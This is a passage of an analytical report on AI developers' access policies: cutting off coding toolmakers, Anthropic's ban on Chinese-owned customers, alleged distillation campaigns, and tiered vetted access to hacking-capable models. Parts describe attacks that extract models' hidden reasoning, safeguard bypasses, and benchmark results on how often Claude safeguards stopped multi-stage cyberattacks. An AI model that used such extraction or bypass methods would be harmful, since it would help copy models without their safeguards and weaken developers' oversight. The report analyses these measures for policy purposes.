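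If the developer refuses to supply the rival, it loses the $20,000, but a share *s* of the programmers switch to the developer's own tool, which brings in $60,000 × *s*. Refusal is profitable when 60,000*s* > 20,000, which means that more than a third of the programmers must switch. If 400 programmers switch, the developer gains $4,000 a month, and if only 300 do, it loses $2,000 a month.

Other effects of the refusal can move this threshold a long way:

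| What else happens | Effect on monthly profit if it refuses | Share that must switch |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | more than 1/3 |
| other toolmakers lose trust and buy less | −$10,000 | more than 1/2 |
| 400 programmers stay with the rival and buy the model with their own keys, at $20 profit each | +$8,000 | more than 1/5 |
| the developer is short of computing power and sells all the freed capacity at the same profit | up to +$20,000 | any at all |

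Reputation is the main restraint on developers cutting off customers. Other toolmakers that see it happen may start buying models from several developers. Windsurf made a similar argument when it said that Anthropic's conduct would harm many companies in the industry.

When programmers can use their own API keys, a developer's refusal to supply a coding tool harms them less, but the developer also loses less income by refusing. A shortage of computing power reduces that loss further, so the limited computing power that Kaplan mentioned also meant that Anthropic could turn Windsurf away at little cost.

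Fear of distillation also lowers the threshold. If the developer expects copying to cost it $8 a month for each programmer it serves through the rival, supplying each one is worth only $12 a month, and refusal becomes more profitable if more than a fifth of them switch. OpenAI's worry about its outputs and an ordinary commercial calculation would then lead to the same decision.

Rival models have a different effect, because they change how many programmers switch. If the rival's tool offers no other good model, perhaps half of its programmers would follow the withdrawn model to the developer's own tool, and the developer would gain $10,000 a month. If the rival's tool offers two others that are nearly as good, most programmers would choose one of those. If only 100 switched, the developer would earn $6,000 a month from them, $14,000 less than if it had kept supplying the model.

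Cursor's users could choose Claude, Grok and other models, which suggests that OpenAI had less to gain from cutting Cursor off than a developer without close competitors would. IDC still expected the cutoff to strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who wanted OpenAI's models. Both points may be right, because the programmers behind Truell's 5% had chosen OpenAI's models even though Claude was available in the same tool, so they may have been unusually willing to follow those models to Codex. Nobody has published how many would have done so.

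### The effect on programmers

Windsurf immediately removed direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 for users on its free plan and on trials of its paid plan. It cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to offer them a substitute. Programmers who wanted to use Claude 4 in Windsurf needed their own API key, and Techzine reported that several had told TechCrunch this was more expensive and more complicated. Windsurf had reached $100 million in annual revenue that April, and its main competitors could offer the new Claude models without requiring users to supply a key.

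Cursor's users had eleven weeks to prepare for the withdrawal of OpenAI's models, which did not happen. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), a personal API key would have worked for chat and for agents, which carry out longer tasks, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool. Programmers would have had to pay for it separately, because a ChatGPT subscription includes no API credit. They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor or switched to another model.

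A company whose staff had adapted their work to one model would also have needed to test a replacement and perhaps rewrite its instructions and automated tasks. OpenAI's reversal of the announcement made this work unnecessary, but any company that did it before 12 November had already paid for it.

### What notice and change-of-control clauses protect

A change-of-control clause protects a supplier from having its customer replaced by one it would not have chosen. OpenAI had agreed special terms with a start-up that had been its customer for nearly four years. Without such a clause, SpaceX could have bought the start-up and gained access to OpenAI's models on terms that OpenAI might never have offered it. The supplier may also have told its customer about prices and release plans that it would not want a competitor to see.

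The same clause gives the supplier a strong bargaining position. SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for Cursor and had reason to keep it attractive, and OpenAI could threaten to leave without proving that anyone had broken a rule. A narrower clause could allow cancellation only if the new owner develops competing models or has broken the supplier's terms before. OpenAI could have used even that version against SpaceX, but not against a buyer such as a private investment firm.

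Windsurf's contract with Anthropic is not public, so it isn't clear what right Anthropic relied on. An ordinary change-of-control clause would not have applied, because Windsurf's owner had not changed.

Notice periods protect the customer and its users. Windsurf had less than a week and could do little but ration the access it had left, whereas Cursor had 76 days in which it could negotiate and its users could test other models. A supplier can also use a long notice period to see whether the customer will accept stricter terms.

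But OpenAI's notice covered only the models that Cursor already had. Developers release new models every few months, so a tool that gets no new ones may lose customers well before its notice period ends. To be fully protected, a toolmaker would need a promise that it could also sell new models until the contract ended. European law does not provide this protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

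## The ban on Chinese-owned customers and measures against distillation

OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner because of what Elon Musk's companies had done. Anthropic has a broader rule and refuses any customer with a Chinese majority owner, whatever that customer has done. Both companies also accuse Chinese AI developers of copying their models, and their defences against copying affect customers with no connection to China.

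### The 50% test

Anthropic already banned the use of Claude in China and other "unsupported regions", but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it tried to close this gap with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which excludes organisations controlled from an unsupported region through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The ban also covers customers who get Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

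Suppose a technology group in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80% of a software company in Germany. The holding company is clearly barred, because 60% is over the limit. Whether the German company also has a Chinese majority owner depends on how indirect ownership is counted, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen group only 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The US Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions instead follows the chain of majority stakes, and by that method the group is the majority owner because it controls the holding company, which controls the German one. Anthropic's wider wording about control would probably exclude the German company either way.

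The wider wording also matters for stakes below the 50% threshold, because a Chinese group with 45% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the directors would still be in control. But the 50% test counts only stakes held by companies, so it would not exclude a start-up owned by Chinese citizens living in Singapore.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

The first reason Anthropic's announcement gives is legal. Authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that such companies find it hard to resist wherever they operate. This reason best explains why the test is based on ownership, since a parent company in Shenzhen is still subject to Chinese law if it opens an office in Singapore.

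Anthropic feared that these companies would use Claude to build applications that end up serving foreign armies and intelligence services. It also said they could use distillation to advance their own AI development and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those US companies, so it is openly stating a commercial and strategic aim.

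Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China. The rule fits that position, which is modest evidence that his stated concern about security is sincere, although such sanctions would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors.

### Lost revenue and competitors' rules

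An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company would lose some business to competitors and put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, The Decoder reported. Anthropic had said that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. A cost of $200 million a year would be about 4% of that.

OpenAI and Google have also kept mainland China off the lists of countries where they offer their APIs, but those lists depend on where the customer is. Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies incorporated abroad, according to Free Press Journal. The Decoder called the rule the first of its kind from a major US developer. If Anthropic is still the only one, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that it turns away can buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic loses a sale for little security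 benefit.

### Access by Ant and ByteDance

In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that large Chinese companies were using Claude despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, including five ByteDance employees, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law.

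The ownership test is meant for arrangements like Ant's. ByteDance's is harder to catch because the official customer is a private individual, and Anthropic would have to find out who employs them. The newspaper was reporting on tools such as Claude Code and did not accuse either company of distillation.

Anthropic replied that it explicitly prohibits such access, keeps improving its detection systems and works with partners to identify and ban the accounts.

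### The distillation accusations of 2026

Distillation is a normal technique. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often use the method on commercial models. The 2026 accusations are that developers distilled models covertly and without permission.

In a memo sent to the US House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its restrictions. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to The News.

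Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

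In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusations to seven developers and gave figures for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
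| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which Anthropic said had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the developers. They also include more than copied answers, since Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Euronext, the June letter listed 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, which is about 640,000 a day. The September figure works out to more than twice that daily rate for an overlapping period, so either the campaign grew very fast or Anthropic later traced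 more accounts to Alibaba.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. This supports Anthropic's warning about military use, although the customer apparently believed they were using Moonshot's model.

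OpenAI made more specific claims that autumn. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on 30 September, describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of this but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). In November it also named DeepSeek and said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to Congress that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

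Anthropic has described its evidence in detail, but has not published the account records that would let outsiders check who was behind the requests. The US government has backed the accusations. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the short units of text that models process, since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports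 that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction.

Five of these six companies are also on Anthropic's list. This overlap is some corroboration, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and OpenAI. StepFun appears only on the government's list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only on Anthropic's.

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander". China's commerce ministry rejected the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately answer requests for comment. The US has so far responded mainly with warnings. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

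### Identity checks and hidden reasoning

When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, sometimes with a government-issued document, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on student, start-up and security-research accounts, which it says distillers exploited most often. Identity checks are justified because a supplier can't apply an ownership rule to customers who give false names. But honest users may also have to hand over personal documents if an automated system flags their accounts.

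Hidden reasoning affects many more people. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is valuable for training other models because it can contain steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers summaries instead of the full text. Both say that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is also the safety reason Anthropic gave for its non-compete clause.

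OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that tested part of this argument. OpenAI trained two copies of one model on another model's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. But after further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested, and with less computation the other copy did better, according to OKDiario. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. The study supports this conclusion only weakly, and it suggests that a competitor can learn a good deal from what customers are still allowed to see.

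OpenAI's defences seem to keep the reasoning hidden. In its own tests, automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning text they can't read and need it to supervise models that carry out long tasks unattended. He argues that it often gives the first sign that a task is going wrong, so hiding it may let a destructive action go ahead. A measure meant to improve safety therefore also creates a safety risk. OpenAI and Anthropic can still monitor the full text, but they know less than the customer about what the task was supposed to achieve. Showing the text to customers whose identity they had checked would reduce the problem.

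Anthropic has also restricted how software can manage a conversation. An API customer normally sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that affected customers can no longer alter the messages, instructions or tools that preceded this reasoning, because distillers often did so to expose it. Many developers made such changes for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. They must now rewrite their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can cost considerably more. Anthropic first applied the restriction to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, but the restriction applies to all customers using its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models.

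Anthropic uses a safety classifier to block requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning. The company says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At that rate, a customer that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to a thousand blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to deter persistent offenders, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. It may therefore occasionally charge a customer for a request it blocked by mistake.

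Customers can at least see these blocks. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June, it told users if it suspected distillation but did not tell them that it was withholding some help with developing frontier models, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it. It then apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

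In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the company's measures had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The company also said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

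### Security, market position and Chinese self-reliance

Chinese critics see these measures as protectionism. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the state-run *Global Times*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and says that Chinese companies, like the rest of the industry, use distillation as a standard technique. According to Fortune (2026), other critics pointed out that Anthropic itself had paid authors in a copyright settlement over pirated books it collected for training. The settlement makes Anthropic's indignation harder to take seriously, but it does not affect whether a copy of Claude would be dangerous.

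Anthropic has money at stake. In its June letter, quoted in Lawfare, it complained that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would pay less for a company whose products others could copy cheaply.

The ownership rule is a poor way to protect Anthropic's market, though. Customers that Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI or Google. As worded, the rule even excludes Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou, and refusing Volvo does nothing to stop a competing model. Fear of distillation doesn't explain the rule well either, because Anthropic continued to supply Cursor after SpaceX bought it, despite Musk's admission about distillation at xAI. The argument about legal demands explains the rule better, since the Chinese government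 could in principle make demands of Geely but not of SpaceX's owners in the US.

A narrower rule might exclude only AI developers and companies with military ties. Anthropic could reply that it can't know what a parent company will ask of its subsidiary. That is fair, but it applies equally to a company with a 49% Chinese owner, which the current rule may allow.

The rule seems to have done little against distillation. Anthropic dates the largest campaign to between May and July 2026, at least eight months after it announced the rule, and says the distillers used false identities. A ban on Chinese-owned customers mainly stops companies that disclose their ownership. It lets Anthropic close an account without proving copying, but the large fall in extraction came after the technical measures, which work regardless of who the customer is.

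How much the copying matters is also uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can produce very large gains in particular skills, especially where a developer lacks its own training methods, but that most of it is fairly benign processing of existing data. Anthropic has claimed that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but neither its figures nor those of the government measure how large that part is.

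The best evidence of danger concerns Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that a US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. Anthropic says that Zhipu drew on American models' hacking skills to build it, and that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. If so, Anthropic's defences protected Fable but shifted some of the copying to other models. Nobody has shown how much weaker GLM-5.3 would have been without the copying.

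Huang warned that buyers who are refused chips will turn to Chinese suppliers, and the same risk applies to AI models. But Claude and ChatGPT were already officially unavailable in China, and the ownership rule extended the ban only to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Many of those can still buy from OpenAI or Google, so the rule has probably done little either to speed up Chinese development or to keep strong models away from companies that answer to Beijing.

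## Vetted access to models with strong hacking abilities

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers leaves Claude open to nearly everyone else. But Anthropic and OpenAI block their models' most dangerous hacking abilities for everyone except members of their trusted access programmes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, because the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

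Blocking dangerous requests for everyone would not work well, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. The security firm Escape gives the example of asking a model to find a broken permission check and prove that someone could exploit it. An attacker could make that request, but so could a defender who wants to fix the flaw before a criminal finds it. Suppliers can learn little about a user's intent from the wording, so they try to find out who is asking.

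### How dangerous the models are

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing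 Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but warned that its simulations might be easier than real targets. The results are still better evidence of danger than suppliers usually offer for their access conditions, because they come from a public body with no stake in Anthropic.

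Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything like it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), the company predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

### The first members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names eleven of them: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.

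Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, invest in it, or both. A list chosen purely for safety would probably have included most of the same companies, even though their selection looks like favouritism. Billions of people depend on their software, so a flaw in Windows endangers far more people than a flaw in a start-up's application.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in water, power, healthcare, communications and hardware. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This explains the choice in general terms, but Anthropic did not say how it made the estimate or how many people an attack had to be able to affect for an organisation to qualify, so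 a company that was left out could not work out why.

Anthropic did not name the countries either, and SecurityWeek noted that it had not listed the new members. The *Financial Times* reported that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Most of the world's countries had no member. Some, such as China and Russia, were already on Anthropic's list of unsupported regions. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic distrusted the government, found no suitable organisation or hadn't got to them yet. Anthropic said it intended to reach many more countries. American organisations also came first when Anthropic restored the next version, Mythos 5, after a US government order had taken it offline.

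Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) pointed out that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic revealed it had filed papers for a possible share offering. This timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive. News of 150 important new users would have pleased investors, but Anthropic had been discussing the programme with its partners and the US government for weeks.

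Keeping the model off the market may not have cost Anthropic much, because it was short of computing power that spring and could sell whatever it had to users of its other models. It also began selling a version of Mythos with safeguards for the general public, Claude Fable 5, within about two months, on 9 June. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted customers get fewer safeguards. This restriction is milder and more precise than withholding the whole model.

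### The three tiers

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a smaller Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security workers. Cycode, a security company that joined, says that Anthropic unblocked members' hacking requests if they also had a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but still blocked everyone's requests that had hardly any defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

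On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes, announcing the change in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*. The new programme has three tiers, each of which includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table draws on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood on 2 December, and on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

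| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | organisations and individuals who do security work | organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfers |
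| What stays blocked | the offensive work in the higher tiers | deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems | the acts forbidden to everyone |
| How Anthropic judges applicants | identity check, description of the work, basic account security | the same, plus proof of experience, background checks and controlled devices | in-depth review together with the US government |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
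| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, but currently longer | none |

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, interference in elections or attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Customers outside the programme can still use Claude to review code, fix known flaws and look for new ones in their own source code.

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks verify the applicant's identity but provide little evidence of their intentions, since a criminal can have a valid passport.

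Anthropic asks much more of Red Team applicants. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. This seems a reasonable way to separate real testing firms from fronts, though it delays honest newcomers who haven't yet found a vulnerability that was published.

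Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic tells other applicants that most organisations defending critical infrastructure don't need this tier, and that running a power grid is not enough to qualify. A water company or hospital that joined Glasswing in June may therefore have wider permissions than an identical one that applied in November. Anthropic had vetted the earlier members once, but joining earlier doesn't make them safer.

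### What each tier lets through

Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges in each setting. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders Through* (2026) gives the results:

| Setting | Attempts that the safeguards interrupted | Successful attacks |
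|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| No safeguards, as in Specialized Access | none | 67.6% |

Thirty-four successes in 50 is 68%, so the Red Team safeguards made no difference to this test. They might still stop an attack on a power station, which Anthropic blocks in that tier. But no technical safeguard stops a Red Team member from attacking ordinary company networks, so safety there depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy members and noticing if one misbehaves.

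The four successes under Defense Access matter too, because this tier is open to individuals and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>). The real figure may be lower, since the successes could all have come from one easy challenge, and a member who kept triggering the safeguards might attract attention. Anthropic said the results gave it confidence in the programme, and they do show that the bottom tier is much more restrictive than the two above it.

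### Refusal and appeal

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic's page describes no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the page mentions no notice period. Sudden withdrawal makes sense if the member has started attacking hospitals, but a security firm that Anthropic has misjudged could lose its main tool overnight, as Windsurf nearly did.

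In October Anthropic also listed reasons it might refuse an applicant. It would consider whether the organisation's main business was defensive, whether Anthropic could confirm its identity, which laws the organisation operated under, and the risk that someone might divert its access or force the organisation to share it. Anthropic would take more care with organisations that mainly served the armed forces, intelligence services or police. By 2 December the page gave much more detailed instructions on what evidence to prepare, but it no longer listed the reasons Anthropic might refuse an applicant who otherwise qualified.

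The reference to compelled access repeats Anthropic's argument for excluding Chinese-owned companies. If applied consistently, that argument could also count against applicants in many other countries, including the US, whose governments can demand help from companies. Anthropic hasn't published how it compares legal systems, and the US government helps it review applicants for the top tier.

### OpenAI's programme

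OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which takes companies and individuals, as Anthropic's Defense Access does. Escape announced that it had joined OpenAI's scheme one day and Anthropic's the next, and a writer on bubbles.town describes enrolling in OpenAI's scheme before applying to Anthropic's. OpenAI also has a programme named Daybreak, which has given defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised tasks.

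OpenAI tightened its limits when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking on its own scale. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through Daybreak and relax the safeguards for those it admitted. Both companies therefore now have a restricted model for the public, a looser one for vetted defenders and almost unrestricted use for very few.

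Having two schemes weakens each company's power over defenders, because someone Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. It also makes the public only about as safe as the laxer vetting allows, because a dishonest applicant needs to fool only one company. Honest customers who find one company's checks annoying can switch to the other, which gives both companies a reason to make joining easier. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access may partly reflect that pressure, though defenders also need quick answers during an attack.

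### Price and data retention

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68% less. A company that used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens to scan its software would have paid $3,750 with Mythos Preview and would pay $1,200 with Mythos 5.2.

A high price would be a poor safety measure, because a criminal gang expecting millions in ransom can pay $3,750 more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. The lower price helps defenders with small budgets, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling to many more customers than the original 50. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits partly address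 the problem that maintainers of the most widely shared code often can't pay anything.

Anthropic keeps customers' requests to Mythos models, and the answers, for 30 days by default. It says it needs these records to detect misuse. That reason is convincing for Red Team members, because the safeguards hardly restrict them. Each request in an attack may look harmless, and investigators may recognise the attack only when they read the requests together.

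Retention is a serious demand to make of a security team, because its requests may contain source code, passwords left in that code and details of unfixed flaws. Anyone who broke into the stored records would have a list of ways to attack Anthropic's customers. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on the records while keeping them in computing infrastructure that the customer controls. This would resolve most of the concern, but as of 2 December Anthropic had not made it generally available.

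Until then, organisations that already have permission to use the models without data retention can continue to do so for internal work within the programme. Newcomers without that permission have to accept retention. The exception leaves a gap if retention is essential for catching misuse. If some customers are trustworthy enough to go without it, new ones might be too. Anthropic probably wanted to avoid breaking existing agreements with valuable customers.

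The retention rule also excludes most customers of Bedrock, a service run by Anthropic's partner Amazon through which many businesses use Claude. Bedrock doesn't yet let people review the warnings that Anthropic's automated systems raise, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Excluding so many of a partner's customers is some evidence that Anthropic takes the monitoring seriously and didn't design the rule only to please its partners. The harm to Anthropic is limited, since the same businesses can use a separate Claude service that it offers on Amazon's cloud.

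### What members gain over their rivals

According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026), shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March 2026 when *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing Mythos. By mid-April, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest of these companies, were already using the model, while smaller competitors couldn't buy it. Membership is also good publicity. Cycode and Escape announced theirs to customers, and Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) covered ArmorCode's admission in August.

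Security firms earn their money from clients, and ordinary membership covers only work on the member's own systems. A firm needs separate approval for each service or product it sells. Anthropic treats the two differently:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic has accepted applications since October.
- In a product, such as an automatic scanner, clients use something the firm has built on Claude. Anthropic accepted no applications for products in October. By December it accepted them at the Defense level, provided that clients could not direct the model or see its raw answers.
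- Products that let clients give Claude their own instructions remain closed to applicants.

These distinctions have a good safety reason. A product that passes a client's instructions straight to Claude would let unvetted people use its hacking abilities, whereas a finished report gives them much less access to those abilities.

Anthropic, however, sells its own scanner. Claude Security examines a company's code and suggests repairs, and since August business customers have been able to run it on Mythos 5. Anthropic also said in August that it was working with its cybersecurity partners to put Mythos 5 into their products. A firm that wasn't a partner had no way to get a competing scanner approved until some time after late October. Checking products doesn't explain much of the delay, because Anthropic now aims to decide on each one in about a week. It may have needed those months to write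 rules for companies it knew less well.

The delay may have shut rivals out of the market, though no published evidence shows that Anthropic delayed the approvals to protect Claude Security. Anthropic and its chosen partners gained, and the losers were mostly small security firms. A clear test would be whether Anthropic now approves firms with rival scanners as readily as firms that don't compete with its own scanner.

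### What the partners found

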